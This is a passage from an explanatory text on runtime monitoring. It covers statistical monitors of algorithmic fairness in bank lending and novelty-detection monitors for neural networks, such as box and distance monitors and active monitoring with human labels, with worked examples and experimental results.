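Most intervals in the previous section are valid only while the bank's approval probabilities stay fixed and the monitor observes every state of the lending process. Banks revise their policies, and an outside auditor rarely sees everything that goes into a decision. Monitors exist for some of these cases, but each requires a new assumption or addresses a narrower question.

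### No long-run guarantee without an assumption

Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can conclude nothing about a system's long-run fairness if the system may change in any way at any time. Their proof uses a coin that lands tails on every toss until it switches permanently to heads, which may happen after any number of tosses or never.

Suppose the monitor has observed a million tails in a row. The long-run share of heads is 0 if the coin never switches and 1 if it switches at any later toss, because a finite run of tails has no weight in an infinite average. The first million tosses are the same in every case, so the monitor has to output the same interval for all of them. To be correct, that interval must include both 0 and 1, so it covers the whole range and adds nothing to what was known before the first toss. The same argument applies after a billion tails, so waiting doesn't help.

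A bank that has treated both groups equally for ten years could likewise start refusing everyone in group B tomorrow. Any guarantee about its future behavior depends on an assumption about how it can change, and more data can't replace that assumption.

### Past outcomes, past biases and the current bias

Questions about the past are easier, but "fair so far" can mean several things. Cano and colleagues consider a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, can change between tosses, and they define three quantities. The average outcome is the share of heads so far. The average bias is the mean of the probabilities behind those tosses. The current bias is the probability of heads on the latest toss. In this example the bias falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.2:

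| Toss | Result | Current bias | Average bias | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | heads | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | tails | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | heads | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | heads | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 6 | tails | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 7 | heads | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 8 | tails | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

After eight tosses, the average outcome suggests a coin that favours heads, the average bias suggests a nearly fair coin, and the current bias strongly favours tails. If heads stands for a granted loan, the average outcome shows how often a group received loans, which depends partly on luck. The average bias shows how the bank's policy treated the group over the whole period, which matters to a regulator investigating past conduct. An operator deciding whether to retrain the model needs the current bias, because it shows how the bank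 treats the group now.

The three also differ in how hard they are to monitor. A monitor can compute the average outcome exactly, by counting. It has to estimate the average bias, but the pointwise margin is the same as for a fixed coin, however the bias moves. This follows from Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to observations that depend on earlier ones. The current bias is the hardest to estimate because it may last for only one toss, which reveals almost nothing about it, so the monitor needs some assumption about how the bias changes.

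The averages also react slowly, because toss number t can move either of them by at most 1/t. If a coin lands heads on half of 10,000 tosses and then always lands tails, the average outcome takes another 1,111 tosses to fall to 0.45.

### Hidden states

An auditor may see each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. Even if the full process is a Markov chain, the sequence of visible events often is not, because earlier events can give information about the hidden state that the latest event does not.

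One of the two coins from earlier sections lands heads with probability 0.9, and the other lands tails with probability 0.9. Someone starts with one at random and swaps it for the other with probability 1% before each new toss. The monitor observes only the results of the tosses. After three heads in a row, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.89, because the heads-biased coin is almost certainly in use. After two tails and a head, the probability is only 0.25. The latest toss is heads in both cases, so it does not determine the probability of the next result on its own.

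Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor designed for a single fixed coin would report with high confidence that such a process is biased. If the swap probability is only 0.01%, the first coin will probably stay in use for at least 1,000 tosses. If that coin is the heads-biased one, the uniform interval after 1,000 tosses runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, although half of all tosses land heads in the long run.

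*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) describes a monitor for processes with hidden states. The paper assumes that the process can always get from any state to any other and does not cycle through its states with a fixed period. It also assumes that the process starts in its stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The expected value of every observation then equals the long-run average, so early observations don't distort the estimate. This assumption about the start is reasonable for a bank's system that has run unchanged for years, but not for a system that launched last week.

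The monitor also needs an upper bound τ on the mixing time, the number of steps before the starting state hardly matters. In a slowly mixing process, neighbouring observations largely repeat the same information. For a property of single events with values between 0 and 1, the pointwise margin is

√( 9τ × ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t )

This is the Hoeffding margin multiplied by 3√τ, so the monitor needs 9τ times as many observations for the same precision. The two coins with a swap probability of 0.01% have a mixing time τ of roughly 3,500 steps. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires about 5.8 million tosses, compared with 185 tosses of a single fixed coin.

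Someone has to supply τ from knowledge of the system, because a trace cannot show how long the process might stay away from states it has not yet visited. If τ is set too low, the interval is too narrow, and nothing in the monitor's output shows the mistake.

### Billions of observations

Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik tried the monitor on a simulated bank with 171 states, most of them hidden. They assumed a conservative mixing-time bound of about 170,590 steps and monitored two properties at 95% confidence. The simpler property is the probability of seeing "group A, granted" at a given point in the stream minus the probability of seeing "group B, granted". Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for this property and about a trillion for demographic parity.

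These figures are projections. The researchers stopped after about 700 million steps, when the estimates had nearly settled but the intervals still ran from −1 to 1. An operator looking only at the estimate would have seen a stable number but had no useful guarantee of its accuracy.

The obstacle is the supply of loan applications, not computing speed. An average update took 47 microseconds for demographic parity and 18 for the simpler property. In the paper's basic lending model, each application produces three observations, so a bank with a million applications a year would need about 1,300 years to collect enough observations for the simpler property and more than 300,000 years for demographic parity.

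Demographic parity is harder to estimate precisely because it requires division. Suppose "group A" makes up 17% of all observations and "group A, granted" makes up 10%, each with a margin of two percentage points. The approval rate could then be from 0.08/0.19 = 0.42 to 0.12/0.15 = 0.80. The simpler property avoids division, but it mixes approval rates with group sizes. If one group submits twice as many applications, it will usually receive more loans even if the bank approves both groups at the same rate.

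A second test shows how much the bound on the mixing time matters. A random walk moves between the eight corners of a cube, and the monitor sees only which half of the cube the walk is in. Henzinger and colleagues compared a tight bound of 7.45 steps for this process with a looser one of 204.94. Across 100 runs, the tight bound gave much narrower intervals. By the formula, the looser bound makes the intervals 5.2 times as wide, so the same precision takes 27.5 times as many observations.

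The group's later bound, in the 2025 paper by Henzinger and colleagues, requires more observations for properties that involve several consecutive events. For pairs of events, such as a group followed by a decision, it requires twice as many. The paper also gives a uniformly sound version, in which ln(π²t²/3δ) replaces ln(2/δ). At 4 billion observations, this makes the squared margin more than ten times as large. Better bounds could reduce the number of observations needed, but for now an auditor of an ordinary bank would do far better to obtain the missing attributes. With every state visible, the monitor in the earlier example detected a gap of 0.10 after 738 applicants from each group.

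### Populations that respond to decisions

A bank's lending decisions can change its borrowers' credit scores. If many borrowers in one group default, their scores fall, and the gap between that group and another may widen even though the lending policy looked fair. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that tracks the current difference in average credit score between two groups.

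Their method is easiest to see with a coin. The starting bias is unknown, but everyone knows that each head raises the bias by 0.05 and each tail lowers it by 0.05. The monitor subtracts the total shift so far from each outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0:

| Toss | Outcome | Shift before the toss | Outcome minus shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
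| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Every number in the last column has an expected value equal to the starting bias, so their average, 0.74, is an estimate of it. Adding the shift of 0.10 gives an estimated bias of 0.84 at the fifth toss. Five tosses are far too few for a precise answer, but if the shifts are known exactly, the pointwise margin shrinks with more tosses just as it does for a fixed coin.

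For lending, the researchers assume that each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point, each default lowers it by one, within the limits of the scale, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. In a group of 1,000 people, one repayment raises the average score by 0.001. The monitor works without information about the bank's policy or how likely people are to repay. The estimate stays valid even if the bank retrains its model, because the monitor tracks borrowers' scores rather than the model's approval rates.

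The team tested the monitor on traces from ml-fairness-gym, a toolkit for simulating the long-term effects of decisions. At three levels of initial inequality, they compared a bank that only maximised reward with one that also enforced equal opportunity in each decision. The monitor's intervals tracked the true gap in credit scores, and each update took 3 microseconds. As in earlier simulations, the bank that only maximised reward produced the fairer distribution of scores in the long run, though a monitor that checked only equal opportunity would have rated the other bank as fairer.

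In a second simulation, an allocator divided a few units of attention among five or ten locations to discover incidents. Incidents became rarer at locations that received attention and more common at those that received none. The monitor estimated how much the probability of discovering an incident differed between two locations. It gave informative intervals for an allocator that acted at random, one designed to miss as few incidents as possible, and one that also had to meet a fairness constraint.

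Both simulations followed exactly the rules for change that the researchers had given the monitor, but at a real bank those rules may be wrong. Suppose a group of 1,000 people repays 500 loans and defaults on 100. The monitor adds one point to a score for each repayment and subtracts one for each default, so it calculates that the average score has risen by 0.4. If a default actually lowers a score by three points, the average has risen by only 0.2. If the loans were spread evenly over the period, the monitor overestimates the current average by 0.1, which is half the error in the rise, because the wrong shifts have also lowered its estimate of the starting value. The interval keeps narrowing with more data, so it can eventually exclude the true average.

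Scores also change for reasons the bank never sees, such as job losses or debts to other lenders, and the monitor misses these changes. Its estimates also rely on the assumption that each applicant is a random member of the group, but real applicants may be unusually short of money. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs information about how the system changes and must observe every action and reaction. A simple safeguard would be to survey the population's scores from time to time and compare the result with the monitor's interval.

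### Giving more weight to recent events

When nobody knows how a system changes, a monitor can instead estimate its average bias over the recent past. A sliding window averages the last 1,000 outcomes, say, and ignores everything older. Discounting keeps every outcome but gives older ones less weight. It multiplies the running total by a factor r, such as 0.99, before adding each new outcome:

new total = latest outcome + r × old total

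Multiplying the total by 1 − r turns it into an average. With r = 0.99, an outcome loses half its weight after 69 more outcomes. Discounting stores only one number, while the window must store 1,000 outcomes so that it can drop the oldest each time.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, give error bounds for discounted sums that hold however the underlying probabilities change, but the margin eventually stops shrinking as observations accumulate. With r = 0.99, the pointwise 95% margin never falls below 0.096, the margin for 199 equally weighted observations. They prove that, without further assumptions, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

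The coin that switches to always landing tails after 10,000 fair tosses shows the trade-off. The table assumes that, in every average, exactly half of the tosses before the switch are heads, and it uses pointwise 95% intervals.

| Average | Tosses after the switch until the interval excludes 0.5 | Smallest observed bias, as a distance from 0.5, that can cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 276 | none, given enough time |
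| Last 1,000 outcomes | 86 | 0.043 |
| Discounted, r = 0.99 | 22 | 0.096 |

Discounting reacts to the sudden change more than ten times as fast as averaging over the whole history. But if the coin had a constant bias of 0.52, only the whole-history average would reliably detect it. An operator worried about sudden changes and small, lasting gaps could run both monitors and divide δ between them.

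When a monitor estimates a discounted average, its uniformly sound intervals slowly widen as it runs, because it must divide δ among more and more points in time while the effective number of observations stays the same.

Comparing groups also requires choosing when older events lose weight. In the synchronous version of discounting in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, every event reduces the weight of all older ones. In the asynchronous version, an applicant's record loses weight only when another member of the same group applies. Suppose r = 0.95 and every tenth applicant belongs to group B. Under the synchronous rule, the weight of one group B applicant has fallen to 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, by the time the next one applies, so the group's approval rate is effectively an average over about four people. Under the asynchronous rule, it is an average over about 39, but some of them applied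 hundreds of decisions ago. In tests on demographic parity with the Adult income data, the synchronous version needed less memory.

The paper also covers forward-looking discounted sums, for cases where later decisions can compensate a group for earlier ones. A monitor with finite memory can't always give an exact verdict on such a sum, because future events may push a borderline value over the limit. With a small tolerance, the monitor only has to wait for a finite number of further events, which is at most 37 for a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01 on the average.

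### Late outcomes

The monitors for changing credit scores assume that a borrower repays or defaults in the same step as the bank's decision. Henzinger and colleagues note that reactions can lag in practice. For loans, this delay can distort the results. Suppose a bank makes 100 three-year loans, of which 80 will eventually be repaid. After one year, eight borrowers have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying. A monitor that counted only loans with known outcomes would report a repayment rate of zero. If group B started borrowing more recently than group A, group B would look less reliable for this reason alone.

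The remedy is to count every loan at the same age, as the COMPAS monitor did by waiting 730 days for each defendant, but the verdict then describes old decisions. A bank that retrains its model every year would never get a complete verdict on equal opportunity for the model in use, so it would have to rely on measures available sooner, such as demographic parity.

### Repayment seen only for approved loans

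Cano and colleagues note that the classical machine-learning setting assumes the bank eventually learns whether each applicant would repay, whatever it decides. A real bank never learns this about the people it refuses. The 200 invented applicants in the first section show how much this matters. In group A, 48 borrowers repaid and the bank refused 40 people. If none of those 40 would have repaid, the bank lent to everyone who would repay, a rate of 1. If all of them would have, the rate is 48/88, or 0.55. In group B, with 32 repaid loans and 56 refusals, the rate lies between 0.36 and 1. The gap in equal opportunity, A's rate minus B's, could therefore be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.64. A million applicants in the same proportions would give the same range, because the uncertainty comes from the unknown outcomes, not the sample size.

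Outside figures on how many people in each group would repay can replace the missing data, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, but any error in them affects the verdict. The bank could instead approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 185 such loans in each group, it could estimate the share of that group's refused applicants who would repay, with a margin of error of 0.1 at 95% confidence for each group. If a large bank had the proportions in the table and its estimates equalled the true shares, the range of possible gaps would narrow to about −0.18 to 0.16. The bank would lose money on the defaults, and some borrowers would have debts they couldn't repay.

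### Unrecorded group membership

When a bank doesn't record applicants' groups, an auditor may try to infer them from surnames or postcodes. Suppose the groups are equally large and the inference is wrong for 20% of each, regardless of the bank's decision. With true approval rates of 0.60 and 0.44, the measured rates are

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.568

0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.472

The true gap of 0.16 appears as 0.096. If the tolerance is 0.10, a monitor with enough data would wrongly certify the bank as compliant.

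An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it by dividing the measured gap by 0.6. This also divides the margin of error by 0.6, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many applicants. The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions. For example, if the bank favours certain postcodes and the auditor infers group membership from postcodes, the measured gap can be larger than the true one.

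## Detecting novel inputs and learning from them

Nobody can write a formula that decides from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian. Engineers use neural networks for such tasks because, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a network can learn from examples when a full specification is impossible. A monitor therefore has no definition of the right answer to check the network against, but it can check whether an input resembles the training data and, if it does not, warn that the network's answer may be unreliable.

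Without such a warning, unfamiliar inputs are easy to overlook, because an ordinary classifier always assigns an input to one of the classes it has learned. A network trained only on images of cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

### Novelty, error and violation

A novelty is an input of a kind absent from the training data, a misclassification is a wrong answer from the network, and a violation is a breach of the system's specification. Each can occur without the other two. For example, the delivery robot that must stay at least 2 metres from people might use a network to recognise them in camera images.

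Someone walks past the robot in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training data. The network still recognises a person and the robot keeps its distance, so the input is novel but there is no error or violation. Later, the network labels a man in an ordinary coat 5 metres away as a lamp post. This is a misclassification, but the input is not novel, because he looks much like thousands of people in the training data, and there is no violation, because the robot never goes near him. Finally, the network correctly recognises a woman in ordinary clothes, but the robot brakes too late on ice and stops 1.8 metres from her, which is a violation even though the input is familiar and the classification is correct.

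A network always misclassifies an object of an unknown class, because the right answer is not among its options. Most experiments in this section use such objects as the novel inputs and count a warning as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong, whether or not the input was novel.

### Boxes around neuron values

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built a monitor that compares the values of a neural network's units, called neurons, with those seen in training. They assume that in the layers of neurons close to the output, images of the same class produce similar values, which differ from those of other classes.

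To build the monitor, an engineer runs the trained network on its training data and records the neuron values at one of these layers for each image the network classifies correctly. A clustering program then divides each class's records into groups of similar ones, adding groups until another brings little improvement. For each group, the monitor stores every neuron's lowest and highest value. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron.

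The paper illustrates this with a layer of two neurons and one group per class:

| Class | Recorded values | Box, neuron 1 | Box, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| 2 | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

For each new input, the monitor checks only the boxes of the class the network predicts. If the network predicts class 1 and the values are (0.45, 0.47), the monitor accepts the prediction. If the values are (0.20, 0.40), it raises a warning regardless of which class the network predicts. It also raises a warning if the network predicts class 1 and the values are (0.02, 0.30), because those values fall in the other class's box.

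Clustering keeps the boxes tight. If the images of one class formed two separate groups, a single box around both would also cover the empty space between them, and a novel input there could go undetected.

A point outside every box shows that the network has processed the input in a way that no group of training images covers. A point inside a box is much weaker evidence that the input is familiar, because a very different image can produce similar values. The monitor never warns about an image used to build it, but it can warn about new images of familiar classes. Suppose a box is built from 1,000 images. The next ordinary image of that class has a 2/1,001 chance, or about 0.2%, of giving a particular neuron a new highest or lowest value. If 40 neurons varied independently, the chance that at least one left its range would be 1 − (1 − 2/1,001)⁴⁰, or about 8%.

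Using more training images or larger boxes reduces these false alarms, but with larger boxes the monitor also misses more novel inputs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that false alarms disappear once no further image of a known class could enlarge any box, but nobody can confirm that this condition holds for a camera in the street. For a set of German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser groups and made the boxes 10% larger. The check is fast, taking about 2 seconds on a laptop to monitor four layers for 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

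### Patterns, confidence scores and design conditions

An older kind of monitor records only the pattern of which neurons are on, with a value above zero, and which are off. It warns when an input produces a pattern that did not occur in training. In the example above, all four images of class 1 turn both neurons on, so this monitor would accept values of (0.9, 0.9), which are far outside the box. But a pattern monitor can also reject combinations that a box accepts. If every training image turned on exactly one of two neurons, a pattern monitor would reject an image that turned on both, while a single box covering the two ranges might accept it. The pattern monitor that Henzinger and colleagues tested took 17 seconds for the 10,000 digits and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

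A monitor can use a classifier's confidence scores to detect novel inputs without keeping a record of the training data. A classifier usually converts its final outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the monitor can reject any answer whose largest number is below a threshold such as 0.9. But training does not teach the network to give low scores to unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues tested a network trained on three kinds of clothing with a fourth kind, and it tended to answer with high confidence, as it did for the three kinds in its training. Confidence can also be low for other reasons, such as a blurred picture of a familiar object.

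A monitor can instead check whether conditions match those engineers designed the system for, such as daylight or dry weather. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes such a monitor for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline. One example specification is that the plane must not be more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than 10 time steps. Engineers don't know in which conditions the network will cause the plane to violate this rule.

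Torfah and colleagues use simulated runs to build a monitor. A program varies the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position, and records whether the plane strays. It cuts each run into short segments and labels each segment by what happens a few steps later. A learning algorithm then uses the labeled segments to produce the monitor, which predicts trouble early enough for a person to take over. The monitor should use only data that reliable sensors can supply in flight. The researchers advise against using the camera images, because the network that processes them is the component in doubt.

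### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the design limits. The second measured four properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejected extreme values. The third was a box monitor. They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

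| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Design limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of images, not far below the monitors' 9.7% in the table. A pilot who relied on the accepted images would have met an error in 17.7% of them, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The box monitor was the most selective of the three. The first monitor is meant to keep the system within its design limits, so some of the answers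 it rejects will happen to be correct.

The researchers also damaged the images with blur, fog, noise and similar effects. With the strongest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, which is a sensible response to a malfunctioning camera. The box monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of images and missed them in 76.9%. It examines the neuron values behind each runway the network reports, so it may have nothing to examine when the network reports none.

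### Measuring the distance

The original box monitor gives the same warning for a point just outside a box and for one far away. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance. For each neuron, the monitor takes the difference between the new value and the centre of the group, and divides it by the box's radius for that neuron. The largest result is the distance:

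distance = maximum over all neurons of |centre − value| ÷ radius

Suppose a group has its centre at (2, 5) and radii of 1 and 2, so that the box runs from 1 to 3 for the first neuron and from 3 to 7 for the second. For an input with values (2.5, 9):

first neuron: |2 − 2.5| ÷ 1 = 0.5

second neuron: |5 − 9| ÷ 2 = 2

The distance is 2, which exceeds the starting threshold of 1 (the edge of the box), so the monitor warns. Dividing by the radius accounts for differences in scale between neurons. When a class has several groups, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one.

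Only the largest deviation counts, so an input passes if all 40 neurons reach 0.9 but triggers a warning if one neuron reaches 1.1 and the rest are at zero. However, the number gives a person reviewing warnings some idea of how unusual each input is, and the threshold can now vary by class and over time.

### Active monitoring

Lukina and her co-authors used this monitor in a procedure they call active monitoring, in which a person labels unfamiliar inputs and the system learns from the labels. For each input, the network predicts a class and the monitor computes the distance to that class. If the distance is within the threshold, the system returns the prediction and nobody checks it. Otherwise, the system asks a person for the correct label and adds the labelled image to its data. An extended version of the paper by Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, distinguishes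 three results:

| The person's label | What it means | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A class the network has not learned | The input was a novelty | Retrain the network to add the class |
| A known class other than the predicted one | The network made an ordinary error | Retrain the network to improve it |
| The predicted class | The warning was a false alarm | Adjust the monitor |

A single label does not usually lead to a change. The algorithm adjusts the monitor only when fewer than 90% of its warnings have been correct. It then moves the centres of the groups to fit the new data and raises the threshold for the class concerned:

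new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × (labels needed for a new class ÷ examples of this class so far)

For the handwritten digits, a new class needs 300 labels. If the system already has 6,000 examples of the digit 3 and wrongly warns about one at distance 2, the threshold for that digit rises from 1 to 1 + 1 × 300/6,000, or 1.05. Scaling the increase by this fraction prevents one odd image from enlarging the box too much.

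Two conditions trigger retraining. The first is that people have labelled enough images of a new class. The default is 5% of the average number of training images per class, or 300 for the digits, which have about 6,000 each. The second is that the network's precision, here the share of its predictions that are correct, has fallen below 95% of its original value, which is about 0.94 for a network that started at 0.99.

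To add a class, the algorithm copies the network, replaces only the copy's last layers, and trains the copy on the enlarged data set. It then builds boxes for the new class with a threshold of 1. Lukina and colleagues intend the retrained copy to support further monitoring, not to replace the original network, so putting it into service is a separate decision.

### The 2021 experiment

Lukina and colleagues tested the procedure on five sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST). They first trained each network on about half of the classes, then gave it a stream of images from all of them. They compared the distance monitor with the original boxes, a confidence threshold of 0.9, and a monitor that warned at random. Within each dataset, every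 monitor was allowed the same number of labels, from 1,960 for GTSRB to 11,280 for EMNIST. The table gives the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs.

| Data set | Distance | Boxes | Confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GTSRB | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
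| EMNIST | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The distance monitor did best on four data sets and came third on traffic signs. Kueffner and colleagues explain that traffic signs share many features, so once the network has learned most of them, a new sign can be very close to a familiar one. The comparison is also slightly uneven because each monitor's labels produced a different network. The network learned 34 of the 43 signs with the confidence monitor and 37 with the distance monitor. A network that has learned fewer signs makes more mistakes, so a warning is more likely to be correct.

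The next table compares the accuracy of the adapted networks with that of networks trained on all classes from the start.

| Data set | After adaptation | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The CIFAR-10 result is an improvement, although it looks poor. The original network correctly classified 83% of images from its five classes and necessarily misclassified all images from the other five, so it would have scored about 42% on all ten. The adapted network learned the new classes from far fewer images than full training uses. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also lowered the retraining trigger from 5% to 1% of the average class size, or from 250 labels to 50.

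In these tests about half of the stream came from unknown classes at the start, far more than most deployed systems would meet. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If half of all inputs are novel, 94% of its warnings are correct, but if only 1% are novel, 14% are correct and most of the labelling effort goes to false alarms. Lukina and colleagues name rare novelties as future work.

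In the extended paper, Kueffner and colleagues made the network easier to monitor. They added the monitor's distance to the quantity that training minimizes, so that the network learned to place images of the same class closer together. The weight on this distance is 0.9 when the network classifies everything correctly, and to protect accuracy it falls to zero as accuracy drops to a chosen minimum, such as 90%. In almost all of their tests, the monitor improved and the network stayed about as accurate as before. With this method the system learned 42 of the 43 traffic signs, although the share of correct warnings stayed at 0.67.

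### Novelties that look familiar to the network

Researchers have kept developing box monitors since 2021. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, keep the boxes but count how many monitored values fall outside them. In the example with values (2.5, 9), the count is 1 out of 2. They also monitor several layers at once, where a strict yes-or-no test would warn too often.

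They report the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one; guessing would give 50%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the result was 94.5% for very different images, such as handwritten digits and textures, and 90.7% for photographs of other everyday things. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the results were 88.0% and 77.5%. Adding earlier layers had raised the CIFAR-100 network's score for very different images from 83.5% to 88.0%, but lowered its score for similar ones from 79.6% to 77.5%. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which photographs of different objects share.

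Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring cannot solve the problem of detecting new objects that resemble familiar ones. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure on its neuron values scored 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Telling a cat from a truck does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network is unlikely to learn them. A dog then produces much the same values as a cat, and a monitor that uses only those values cannot tell them apart.

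The same limit appeared in networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on neuron values from both familiar and novel images, although a real monitor would not have the novel images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the more difficult novel images from the familiar ones. They also found that a distance measure improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most informative features. But the best features for detecting one kind of novelty worked worse for others, so an engineer would have to know which kind to expect to choose them.

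The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results support. The scores of Yahiaoui and colleagues show that box monitors do detect many novelties. An operator who can guess which unfamiliar objects are likely to appear can test the monitor on pictures of them, but a good result for foxes would not show that the monitor also detects wolves.

### Missed novelties go uncounted

In active monitoring, people label only the inputs that set off a warning. The system can therefore calculate what share of its warnings were correct, but it can't calculate what share of novelties it caught. Two invented streams show the difference:

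| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Warnings | 150 | 150 |
| Warnings about novelties | 120 | 120 |
| Novelties without a warning | 30 | 880 |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of novelties caught | 80% | 12% |

The operator sees the same warnings and labels in both cases. The novel inputs that the monitor misses in the second stream do not show up in its statistics, and the network keeps misclassifying them.

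Engineers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs. According to *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), detectors with this setting missed 60% to 96% of novel inputs on an earlier benchmark, accepting them as familiar. The paper calls these misses "false positives".

The retraining trigger also misses mistakes that the monitor accepts. Kueffner and colleagues measure the network's performance during use only on inputs that the monitor flagged and a person labelled. Because the monitor is designed to flag unusual inputs, this measure may underestimate the network's performance. If the monitor accepts many of the network's mistakes, the measure may instead overestimate performance, and retraining may never start.

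Labelling a random sample of the accepted inputs would reveal the problem. In the second stream, 8.9% of accepted inputs are novelties, so a sample of 300 would contain about 27. If a sample of 300 contained none, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that novelties make up at most about 1% of accepted inputs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even then, the monitor could have missed almost 100 novelties among 9,850 accepted inputs.

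*ASAT* (2025) uses expert labels to update both the score and the threshold. The share of novel inputs that the system accepts must stay below a chosen level, and within that limit the system aims to accept as many familiar inputs as it can. The guaranteed bounds hold at all times simultaneously, like those of a uniformly sound fairness monitor, provided that the experts' labels are correct and the mix of inputs does not change. The method covers new kinds of objects but not noise or changes in resolution.

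### The cost of labels

At ten seconds per image, the 3,000 labels available for the digits would take a person more than eight hours, and the 11,280 for the letters about 31 hours. Lukina and colleagues assume that someone is always available to label images and always labels them correctly. They acknowledge that for some tasks, such as reading medical images, there may be no such person. People can label warnings in batches, but this delays learning, and the network keeps making the same mistakes in the meantime.

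A label also does not show why an input was unfamiliar. If a monitor for wildlife cameras warns about a zebra, the zebra may be a species new to the network or a known species in unusual light. The network needs a new class in the first case and more varied pictures of the existing class in the second. Tematelewo (2024) notes in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* that most systems handle only one type of novelty. The dissertation introduces a test set of Serengeti camera-trap photographs that contains several types, and a basic system that detects a novelty, identifies its type and chooses a response.

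### Familiar inputs and wrong answers

A network can give a wrong answer even when an input closely resembles its training data. Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes, as when the robot mistook the man for a lamp post. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, by changing an image enough to alter the network's answer but too slightly for people to notice.

Weather stations are a simple example without a neural network. A rain gauge blocked by dust reports zero rainfall. Zero is also the most common correct reading in most places, so a monitor that compared each reading with past ones would find nothing unusual. Tematelewo studied methods that compare each gauge with nearby stations, since a zero is suspicious when the surrounding gauges report rain. These methods worked well for single blocked gauges but had difficulty with large clusters, as when a dust storm blocks all the gauges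 in a neighbourhood and their false readings agree.

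## Deciding what an alarm should set off

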